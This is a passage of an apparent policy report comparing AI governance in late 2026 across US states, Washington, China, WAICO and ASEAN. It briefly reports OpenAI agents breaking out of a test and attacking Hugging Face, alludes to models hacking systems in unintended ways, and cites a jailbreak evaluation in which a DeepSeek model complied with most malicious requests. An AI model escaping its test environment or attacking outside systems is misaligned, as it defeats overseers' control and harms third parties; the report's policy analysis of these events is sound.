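Pressure from Washington worked better on some other states. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia. Much like California's law, the bill set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and required published safety plans and incident reports. It passed a House committee unanimously, then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

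Colorado replaced its broader 2024 AI Act with a lighter law in May, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and xAI. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides acts like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports these moves and EPIC's objections to them. By late November no court had settled whether federal law overrides such acts. Illinois had meanwhile passed the strictest of the frontier laws, so the threat of a lawsuit evidently did not deter it.

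### Testing by agreement

The federal government has some access to frontier models through agreements with their developers. In August 2024, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which then had a different name, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out two weaknesses in the agreements, which did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include every frontier developer.

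Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a second voluntary scheme and put the security agencies in charge of it. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave them 60 days to set up a procedure. A classified benchmark measures a model's hacking capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether the result makes it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", some of which the two sides choose together.

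The 30 days therefore come before a limited early release, and the public release may follow some time later. The order also says that the section does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

An earlier draft had proposed 90 days instead of 30. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony planned for 21 May because, as Fortune (2026) reported, he disliked parts of the text and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant who attributes the delay to industry pushback, including from the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. The shorter period was easier for companies to accept, but 30 days is little time to study capabilities that the developer itself may not have found.

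The Congressional Research Service notes that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The scheme also focuses almost entirely on cybersecurity, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking might never qualify for review.

### The hold on Claude Fable 5

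On 12 June, ten days after that order, the government showed that it could act without a company's consent. It sent Anthropic an export control directive requiring the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze*, the suspension applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees.

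Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, presumably because it could not quickly separate users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised other developers to consider whether they needed controls that could do so. Anthropic called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026).

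On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for selected American organisations. Four days later it lifted the controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic restored global access on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". This does not formally contradict Executive Order 14409, because the order's disclaimer covers only its own section and the directive relied on separate powers over exports. The distinction may matter little to developers. A developer whose rival's best model has just been offline for more than two weeks has a good reason to offer its own for voluntary review. The hold may therefore have done more than the order's text to make the June scheme effective, though people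 outside the companies cannot easily tell how many have joined for that reason.

Developers learned from the episode that the government might stop a model whose hacking abilities worried it. But the episode produced no rule, and they did not learn what level of ability would lead the government to act or which safeguards would have been enough to avoid the hold.

### An accord that the companies fill in

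On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no new law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording, in which each company commits itself to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, during training and use;
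- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The first layer lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also includes a request that companies ensure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, clearly in response to the summer's incidents.

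Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no single testing method and appoints no common auditor, and that the signatory companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. An accompanying executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. This adds a third official term to the two already defined, the states' "frontier model" and the EU's "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk".

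Officials and the companies moved quickly to set dates for implementing the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates, which were set at a meeting on 3 December. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by the January date.

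The accord's auditors would start about a year before Illinois's compulsory audits under SB 315. Illinois can fine a company, while the accord provides no penalty. But few people know how to audit a frontier developer, so if the accord's auditors settle on a method during 2027, Illinois may find it hard to expect anything very different in 2028. The voluntary accord would then have filled in details of a binding law because it was ready earlier, and companies would have had a large part in deciding what a legally required audit involves.

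### One federal rule, or a federal minimum

Technology companies have asked Congress for a single national rule. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) made their case at a debate in December 2026, arguing that differing state laws are complicated for companies that operate nationwide and especially expensive for small ones. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he also feared that definitions of AI products would conflict and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035.

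Fiefia, the author of the Utah bill, answered that states have acted because Congress has not, and that Congress can learn from the different approaches they try. He objected to a proposal to suspend state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but wants states to keep authority over issues such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. Butler argued for a federal law that matches the strongest state protections, and said ordinary legal principles could then deal with direct conflicts.

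The industry's case is reasonable for AI in general but weaker for frontier safety. The count of 1,134 bills covers every kind of AI law. The three frontier laws share most of their text, and their heaviest duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue, so they add little to the burden on small firms. About $561 billion of the $600 billion is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate is mostly a growth forecast. On the other side, Fiefia's division of labour would leave to Congress the subject on which he, California, New York and Illinois have written bills, and it is sensible only if Congress then acts.

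Congress is less certain to override state laws since the November elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. The main bill, the FRONTIER Act, came from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years. A letter against such a measure was signed by 203 state lawmakers from 42 states. The version introduced in July would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about risks, audits and incident reporting.

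On 19 November Trahan published an outline that reverses much of this. Federal rules would become a minimum, and stricter state laws would remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Even if he does, somebody will have to decide what "stricter" means. If the federal law required an annual audit but allowed ten days for incident reports, New York's law would be weaker on audits and stricter on deadlines. A court would probably have to compare the two clause by clause, and companies would still have several laws to read.

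The election changed less in the executive branch. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) notes that both executive orders and the litigation task force remain in place. Trump can veto bills, and most need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) therefore expects that Congress will hold more hearings and investigations and be less likely to override the states, and that state laws will still set the baseline for compliance. At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

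### Rules from the states, access from Washington

One reading is that federal inaction let a few states write the national rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws have effectively created a national compliance standard, because developers will offer their models in those states and everywhere else. Lawmakers' borrowing from one another is good evidence for this. New York replaced much of its own text with California's, Illinois copied both, and even the FRONTIER Act uses the 10²⁶ threshold.

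The rule has spread among the states, but its requirements are modest. The state laws mainly require a company to publish a framework, follow it and report serious failures. The best-known developers already had frameworks, so the states added a legal duty to keep them and a penalty for ignoring them. As in the EU, the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

On a second reading, Washington does not need rules because it controls access to models and the chips they run on. The hold on Fable 5 took a leading product away from customers worldwide, which no state has attempted. The federal government also controls who can buy chips abroad. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. They also report that in November the department moved to restrict Chinese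 developers' use of such chips in data centres abroad.

Pax Silica extends this approach to allies. The State Department launched the grouping in December 2025 with countries such as Japan, South Korea and Israel, to secure the AI supply chain from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its political declaration covers investment and trusted suppliers but contains no safety rules for models. It is also unclear what members get in return, since the declaration does not entitle them to a particular quantity of chips or to the newest models. The June directive gave partners reason for doubt, because it applied to all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries.

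The two readings concern different decisions. State laws affect what developers document and report, while Washington has shown that it can decide whether a model stays available. Of the two, only the states have produced a text that others copy, so in that sense they set the norm. Washington's power is greater but harder to turn into a norm, because a rival government cannot adopt an unpublished criterion and because the administration reversed itself on Fable 5 within three weeks. Using this power also has drawbacks. During the hold, investors and technology executives warned that it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up, and a foreign company that lost access overnight has reason to keep one of those developers' models in reserve.

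## China's national standards and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's government can issue binding AI rules without waiting for the legislature. The national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issues short measures together with other ministries, and standards committees then supply the technical detail. Internationally, China needs other governments' support, which it has sought in ISO, IEC and ITU. In July 2025 it also proposed an international organisation devoted to AI.

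### Binding measures in months

The CAC's measures rank below laws passed by the legislature, but companies must obey them. In April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, the CAC published draft measures on generative AI. It issued the final text with six other government bodies in July, and the measures took effect on 15 August. They have only 24 articles, which require, for example, lawful training data and a security assessment for any service that could influence public opinion.

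The measures did not explain how to test a model or its data. That task went to TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, whose experts come from government bodies, research institutes and companies. In February 2024 TC260 published a technical document with numerical limits. Providers were to reject a data source if more than 5% of a sample was illegal or harmful. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it was supposed to answer. A revised version became a national standard, GB/T 45654, in April 2025.

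Chinese national standards marked "GB" are mandatory, while those marked "GB/T" are only recommended. But a provider will find a recommended standard hard to ignore if officials use it to judge whether its chatbot may go on sale.

China has other AI standards committees. One mirrors the work of SC 42, and the industry ministry set up another in December 2024. Their subjects overlap, but the central government can settle conflicts between them, so they are not divided in the way that ISO and the EU are, or California and the US federal government.

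### How the labelling standard compares with a European one

The rules on labelling AI-generated content show how a measure and a standard work together. Since January 2023, CAC rules had required labels on synthetic content that might mislead the public. TC260 published a practice guide that August, but there was no national standard. On 14 September 2024, the CAC released draft labelling measures and a draft mandatory standard. The standard, GB 45438, was approved on 28 February 2025, and the CAC and three other bodies issued the measures a week later. Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

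The measures determine who has to label content, and the standard specifies how. The text height of a visible label on an image must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side. An audio file can carry a spoken notice or the letters "AI" in Morse code. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with their name or code and a reference number for the content. Platforms check uploaded files for this hidden label and warn the audience if they find one.

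The table compares this standard with EN 18286, the first European standard for the AI Act.

| | GB 45438, labelling | EN 18286, quality management |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Labelling duty, January 2023 | European Commission's request, 2023 |
| Public draft | 14 September 2024 | End of October 2025 |
| Adoption | 28 February 2025 | 12 July 2026 |
| Legal effect | 1 September 2025 | 14 October 2026 |
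| Starting point to adoption | Just over two years | About three years |
| Public draft to adoption | Five and a half months | Eight and a half months |
| Public draft to legal effect | Eleven and a half months | Eleven and a half months |

China was faster, but by less than its reputation suggests. Both texts took legal effect the same length of time after their drafts became public, although the Chinese interval includes six months for companies to prepare. Labelling is also a narrower subject than quality management. The EU's own labelling duty began on 2 August 2026, eleven months after China's, and providers of systems already on the market had until December to comply.

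China had a clearer advantage in coordinating dates. The CAC published the measures and the standard together and gave them the same starting date, so companies knew how to comply before the detailed duties began. European legislators set the dates first and had to move them when the standards were late. China had not avoided this problem entirely, since companies had been subject to the older labelling duty for more than two years before a national standard explained it.

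Chinese officials could work this way because the regulator that wanted the rule also guided the people writing the standard, and no foreign standards body had a vote. Anyone could comment on the drafts, but the officials decided what to do with the comments. To move as fast, Europe would have to give up much of the national voting and probably the European Commission's separate assessment.

### Frontier risks are mostly in the non-binding texts

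TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework warns that AI could give people knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and that a system could escape human control. It says developers should remove sensitive information on such weapons from training data, and people should be able to intervene when a system behaves dangerously. The second version also proposes grading risks by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed.

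The framework is voluntary and lacks the capability thresholds central to the EU code of practice. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework that is also voluntary but closer to the EU design, with "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings.

China's binding rules deal mainly with content, data and cybersecurity. The first category of risk in GB/T 45654 is content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of people's rights. A model could pass tests for these risks and still be able to help someone make a pathogen. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but only in general terms.

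*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) summarises a closed-door dialogue that the Brookings Institution organised in July 2026. Participants said that the three categories of risk in the international AI safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law and influence work on tracking risks. If they are right, the reports have influenced Chinese rules even though no government is obliged to follow them. Participants disagreed about how far this influence extends. Some thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once there was evidence of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks), while others thought recent American actions and new models had already begun to change policymakers' minds.

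### Proposals in the international bodies

China has one vote in ISO and IEC, like any other member, so its influence at home does not carry over. In an earlier case, its large home market was not enough to win approval there for WAPI, its own security standard for wireless networks, over a rival used in the rest of the world. China issued WAPI in 2003 and ordered manufacturers to build it into products sold in the country, but suspended the order the next year after the United States objected. In 2006 the members of ISO and IEC rejected WAPI in a fast-track ballot and approved the rival design from IEEE, which manufacturers of Wi-Fi equipment already supported.

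Approval by an international body does not guarantee use. ITU accepted China's TD-SCDMA as one of its third-generation mobile standards in 2000, but operators outside China hardly used it. In 2019, Huawei and several Chinese partners proposed New IP, a new design for the internet's protocols, at ITU. The IETF and European and American governments objected, and the proposal never became a standard.

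China has done better where others had no established design to defend. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Chinese companies helped shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance, which many developing countries have adopted. It also reports that China led the drafting of new UN rules on automated driving after a workshop in Shanghai, and that all the major car-making powers supported them. Because the Chinese drafters needed a text their competitors could accept, the driving rules are better evidence of skill in committee work than of China imposing its domestic rules.

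China is most prominent in the early stages of developing standards for AI agents. Chinese organisations make up 15 of the 16 supporters of the four ITU projects on agent communication described earlier. That figure measures effort more than success, because none of the four standards is finished and developers may use something else.

China has also begun to organise work on testing, which is closer to the concerns of frontier safety. At ITU's summit in Geneva in July 2026, the government research academy CAICT invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and benchmarks for evaluating foundation models (large general-purpose models). Going by Tanner and colleagues' description, the invitation has not yet led to a standard.

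### A new organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, dates the proposal to 26 July. Foreign Ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

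On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement in Shanghai. They include ten African and twelve Asian states, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The remaining signatory is Nicaragua, according to the full list in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, published by the entertainment site Supercar Blondie. The list's regional totals match those from Reuters.

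Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, as recorded in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the business news site Yicai (2026). *Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times, notes that no G7 or EU country was among the original 29.

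Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO is open to every state and deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, helping countries build their own capacity, and encouraging open-source development. It is also meant to "align and coordinate AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards" and promote systems that work together.

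Coordinating standards is a looser task than writing them, since a member could satisfy this part of the mandate by discussing its rules with the others and changing nothing. Members could still use WAICO to agree on a position before a vote in ISO or ITU, much as European countries do through CEN and CENELEC. Each country has one vote in ISO, so 38 members acting together would matter, although many of them may not take part in the relevant committees.

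The decision-making body is a Council of all the members, with a quorum of two-thirds. It decides by consensus, but if every effort to reach consensus has failed, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26. If only 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 members, fewer than half of the total, could adopt a decision. China could not block such a vote alone, although its role as host and its likely share of the budget would give it other influence.

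Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's aims. That condition will matter if companies that sell AI to members also donate.

### From signature to operation

The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Magliveras sees a risk in this, because WAICO could start work with a handful of members and struggle if the rest did not follow. WAICO describes itself as global, but if it had just three members, two would form a quorum and could take decisions for the organisation.

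China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the Foreign Ministry said China was the first country to do so. Russia followed with a government decree in force from 26 November. The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) reports that the agreement itself takes effect on that date, but the date may apply only to Russia's acceptance, since the agreement also needs a third state before it can take effect.

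WAICO has nevertheless begun to meet. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first summit in Beijing where Iran suggested a department for AI ethics. An Iranian official claimed that some members had welcomed the idea. The proposal concerns the organisation's structure and is not yet work on a standard. After China's ratification, its Foreign Ministry stressed practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. It did not mention the technical guidelines that Ma had expected the organisation to start with, which may mean that they have become less of a priority.

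### A voice for developing countries, or an exercise in optics

WAICO's supporters argue that countries without large AI industries have had little say in the rules. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presents WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, and that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thinks it could become a leading international institution. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the launch, said every nation needed a seat at the table.

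WAICO has a gap to fill, since the UN advisory body mentioned earlier found in 2024 that 118 countries were party to none of the seven international AI initiatives it examined. Governments also seem to want the capacity-building that WAICO offers. According to Tanner and colleagues, they were the only group to rank it first in consultations before the UN's July 2026 dialogue on AI, while most other groups put safety first. A body that promises training and technology may therefore attract governments that would see little reason to join one focused on the risks of dangerous capabilities.

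Participants in the Brookings dialogue were much less impressed. They said WAICO had few high-level signatories, no Western members and few African ones, and that it was more about optics than clear commitments.

The African part of this criticism is hard to defend. Ten of the original 29 signatories were African, and Sudan, Tanzania and Togo joined within about two weeks. The remark about high-level signatories could refer to the officials' rank or to their countries' importance. The first reading has some support. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists deputy prime ministers, a minister and a deputy chief of staff among the leading foreign signatories, but no head of government. The second reading is less convincing, since the signatories include China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Russia, which are among the ten most populous countries.

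The criticism about commitments is stronger. The functions that Magliveras lists do not oblige China to provide a set amount of money, computing power or training, and they do not require any member to test its models or report incidents. The signatories were able to establish WAICO quickly partly because they had promised each other so little. Capelouto cites the technology analyst Kyle Chan, who similarly finds China's AI diplomacy symbolically significant but short of substance.

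Signing also leaves governments free to work with the United States. Kazakhstan became a founding member of WAICO three weeks after joining the American-led Pax Silica. Joining both is an easy way for such a government to keep its options open, so the number of signatories is weak evidence of how many would follow a Chinese text if China and the United States disagreed.

### What travels with an open-weight model

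An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese companies release many of them, including Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. Participants in the Brookings dialogue suggested that China had built capacity abroad more through such releases than through diplomatic commitments.

Some writers go further and claim that the models also spread Chinese norms. The Strategist's *Governing AI in the global disorder* (2024) argued that while democracies were writing rules for AI, China was exporting the technology, which made Chinese governance frameworks the default in practice. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a comparable view from a Chinese open-source research institute, which treats open models and WAICO as parts of one approach, in which AI is a public good available without geopolitical conditions.

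There is good evidence that people outside China use the models. Researchers at MIT and the model platform Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up about 17% of the platform's downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American models. Download counts exaggerate use because one developer may download a model many times. But Capelouto names Singapore and the Saudi oil company Aramco among the institutions that seem comfortable adapting Chinese models. The Brookings participants said several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable.

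This adoption does not follow China's diplomatic ties. Neither Singapore nor Saudi Arabia was among the first 37 signatories of WAICO. Cameroon, a founding member, is testing a small model for civil servants that runs on an IBM mainframe. Tanzania, which signed at the end of July, is developing a national model that local start-ups can build with either Chinese or American technology, even though Chinese companies built the country's fibre network. A model's price and quality may matter more to these buyers than whether their government belongs to WAICO.

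Which Chinese norms come with a model depends on where in the system they take effect. Suppose a Kenyan company downloads Qwen and builds an assistant for its customers. The model's parameters include whatever it learned in training, such as a tendency to avoid certain political questions. China requires companies that offer services to the public there to undergo a security assessment and label generated content, but the Kenyan company has no such duties unless Kenya adopts similar rules.

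Chinese models do carry some political framing to users abroad. One test of an assistant built on DeepSeek raised the concern that Beijing's position on Taiwan could affect answers about the island's chip industry. In September 2025 the American testing centre CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives roughly four times as often as the American models it tested.

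The same evaluation gives much less support to the idea that Chinese safety practices spread through Chinese models. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI belongs to a rival government and tested models that are now more than a year old, so these figures can't establish how Chinese developers perform today. But the evaluation shows that a widely used model can reproduce its developer's political framing without having strong protection against misuse.

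The China analyst Samm Sacks, whom Capelouto cites, argues that Chinese open models do not censor information uniformly and that users can change their content restrictions. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to answer questions that the original avoided. Someone could also retrain a model to remove its refusal to discuss biological weapons. Open weights are therefore an unreliable way to export any rule, whether on political speech or safety.

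Capelouto compares the models to China's cheap solar panels and electric vehicles, which set de facto industry standards as they spread. A US State Department spokesperson told him that countries accepting Chinese AI risk becoming dependent on Chinese infrastructure and technical standards. This could happen if they also bought Chinese chips, cloud services and software designed to work together. Countries that adopt only the model are less dependent, because developers can often replace one open model with another. Some of the firms that the Brookings participants described already mix Chinese and American products.

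A foreign law that borrowed its definitions from GB 45438, or a ministry that required TC260's tests when buying an assistant, would be better evidence for the claim about norms. The evidence on adoption instead shows that Chinese companies have given many developers a choice that American companies did not offer on the same terms, and the Chinese companies can withdraw it. Participants in the Brookings dialogue had noticed commercial pressure moving Chinese developers towards staged releases, in which a company does not immediately make its newest model fully open.

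## Other regional bodies: ASEAN, the African Union and the Council of Europe

Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor a market large enough to export their rules through the Brussels effect. They can gain influence by agreeing on a text with neighbours who want the same thing. Three regional bodies with very different members each agreed on an AI text in 2024: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union (AU) and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU.

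| | ASEAN guide | African Union strategy | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 10 at the time | 55 | 46 |
| Agreed | February 2024 | July 2024 | May 2024 |
| Who drafted it | Singapore led | AU officials and African experts, with UNESCO's support | Negotiators from the members, the EU and 11 other states |
| Legal force | None | None | Binding on those that ratify, once in force |
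| Rules specific to frontier models | None | None | None |

### What ten ASEAN governments could accept

ASEAN's charter makes consultation and consensus the basic rule for decisions. Before ministers meet, officials look for wording that no member opposes, and they normally don't vote. Unlike in ISO, one determined government can usually block a text, though the heads of government can agree on another way to decide.

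ASEAN's members include a city-state, an absolute monarchy, one-party states and large electoral democracies. Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* notes that their rules on censorship, misinformation and hate speech diverge widely, and that Thailand has laws against criticising its monarchy. A binding rule on what a chatbot may say would have to suit all of them. ASEAN has made binding treaties on trade, but its digital ministers endorsed a voluntary guide for AI on 2 February 2024.

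The ASEAN (2024) guide is mainly for organisations that develop or use AI. It sets out seven principles, such as transparency, fairness and human-centricity, and asks each organisation to assess a system's risk before deciding how closely people should supervise it. A person may make the final decision, may monitor the system and step in when necessary, or may let it act alone. The guide does not replace any national law.

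ASEAN worked on its AI guide from August 2022 to February 2024. ChatGPT appeared three months after work began, but the guide's rules cover only "traditional AI", such as software that screens job applications. The guide lists six risks of generative AI and leaves the rules for them to a later edition.

### Singapore had a text ready

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and a second edition in January 2020. Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, led the work on the ASEAN guide. In ITU's project description, *The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, IMDA lists more than a dozen documents that the guide drew on, including Thailand's ethics guidelines and China's white paper on trustworthy AI.

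Singapore's framework clearly had the most influence on the ASEAN text. Both divide their advice to companies into the same four parts: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations management, and communication with stakeholders. IMDA says it knew in 2022 that some ASEAN members had no national AI strategy and thought a regional text would help them write their own rules. Those governments received a tested structure with little effort and remained free to depart from it.

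ASEAN's digital ministers launched an extension of the bloc's AI guide to cover generative AI in January 2025 (Juwita, 2025, *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*). Its recommendations fall under nine headings, from accountability and data to safety research and AI for public good (ASEAN, 2025). Singapore had used the same nine headings, in the same order, in a national framework for generative AI eight months earlier.

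In 2022, Singapore's IMDA also launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that combines questions about a company's processes with technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness. It produces a report but sets no pass mark. The original tests suited systems that classify or predict, so in 2024 IMDA and its partners released Project Moonshot for language models. Moonshot runs sets of test questions and automates part of red teaming.

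The extension presents Moonshot, Singapore's software, as its example of good testing and suggests that ASEAN agree on a list of preferred evaluation tools. Being on such a list would give Moonshot an advantage across the region, although no ASEAN text requires anyone to use it.

Singapore's framework is one of the clearest cases of an early text becoming the reference, since the later documents borrow its structure as well as its ideas. Besides moving early, Singapore had officials who could spend 18 months on the ASEAN text, led the drafting, and hosted the meeting that endorsed the result. Agreement was also easier to reach because governments could ignore any paragraph they disliked. In January 2026 Singapore published another framework, for AI agents. If ASEAN's next text has the same headings, that would probably not be a coincidence.

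### Lobbying from Brussels and from companies

The EU wanted ASEAN members to follow its AI Act. The EU and its member states sent officials to at least ten Asian countries, according to *EU’s AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries*, a July 2023 Reuters report published by BusinessWorld. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, said they were trying to get the EU's regulation "copied, applicable and mirrored", as had happened with its data protection law. Seven people close to the talks described the response as lukewarm. Officials from Singapore and the Philippines worried that hasty rules would stifle innovation.

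By October, when Reuters reviewed a confidential draft of the ASEAN guide, the EU had clearly not persuaded ASEAN to follow its approach. The draft had no category of unacceptable risk, which the AI Act uses to ban some systems. A spokesperson for the European Commission then said that the EU was seeking only similar principles, not full harmonisation.

The EU did influence the guide through an older text, the voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote in 2019. ASEAN's drafters consulted these guidelines, and several of the seven ASEAN principles have close equivalents in them. The guidelines were easy to borrow from because they did not oblige ASEAN governments to do anything, while adopting rules like the AI Act's would have required them to set up regulators and fine companies.

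Meta, IBM and Google received the draft for comment. An IBM executive welcomed the draft's close alignment with NIST's voluntary risk management framework. IMDA's list of contributors includes Salesforce, the accounting firm EY, the US-ASEAN and EU-ASEAN business councils and BSA, a software lobby group. It includes no trade union or consumer organisation.

The evidence does not show that the companies caused ASEAN to make its guide voluntary, though they had reason to be pleased with it. ASEAN (2024) called the guide "business-friendly" in a bulletin for investors. Senior officials from three member states told Reuters that they thought the EU had moved too fast, and ASEAN, which decides by consensus and has no regulator of its own, would probably have chosen a voluntary text anyway.

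A consultancy, Accenture, had a closer role in the 2025 extension. ASEAN consulted Accenture's experts, cited its estimate that generative AI could be worth nearly S$6 trillion to the Asia-Pacific region by 2038, and used Accenture's internal programme as one of four examples of good practice. Accenture sells advice on adopting AI, so it had an interest in how the guide balanced growth against caution.

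### Frontier risks "for future consideration"

The 2025 extension devotes one of its more than fifty pages to frontier and systemic risks. It mentions AI assistance with biological weapons and cyberattacks, loss of human control, and systems that pursue goals harmful to people. It recommends further study but proposes no capability threshold or duty to report dangerous results. The executive summary explains that these risks are "not widespread in ASEAN at this time".

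The page also reports a broad consensus that current technology could not escape human control. That view was common in January 2025, but it has been more open to question since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. ASEAN describes its guide as a living document, so it could revise the passage without renegotiating a treaty, though every member would still have to agree.

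ASEAN's reasoning about location is also doubtful, because a model that helps someone plan a cyberattack is no less dangerous in Manila if its developer is in San Francisco. But ASEAN governments would struggle to test the developer's unreleased models, so the extension sensibly advises them to work with national AI safety institutes that already take part in international discussions.

### Vietnam goes further

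The guide did not stop members from writing stricter rules. In December 2025, Vietnam's National Assembly passed a binding AI law, effective 1 March 2026. Much like the AI Act, it sorts systems by risk and places the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. The law firm Freshfields had already detected some influence from the AI Act in proposals for comprehensive legislation in Vietnam and Thailand, though it noted that each had unique features. The EU thus had more success with individual governments than with ASEAN as a whole.

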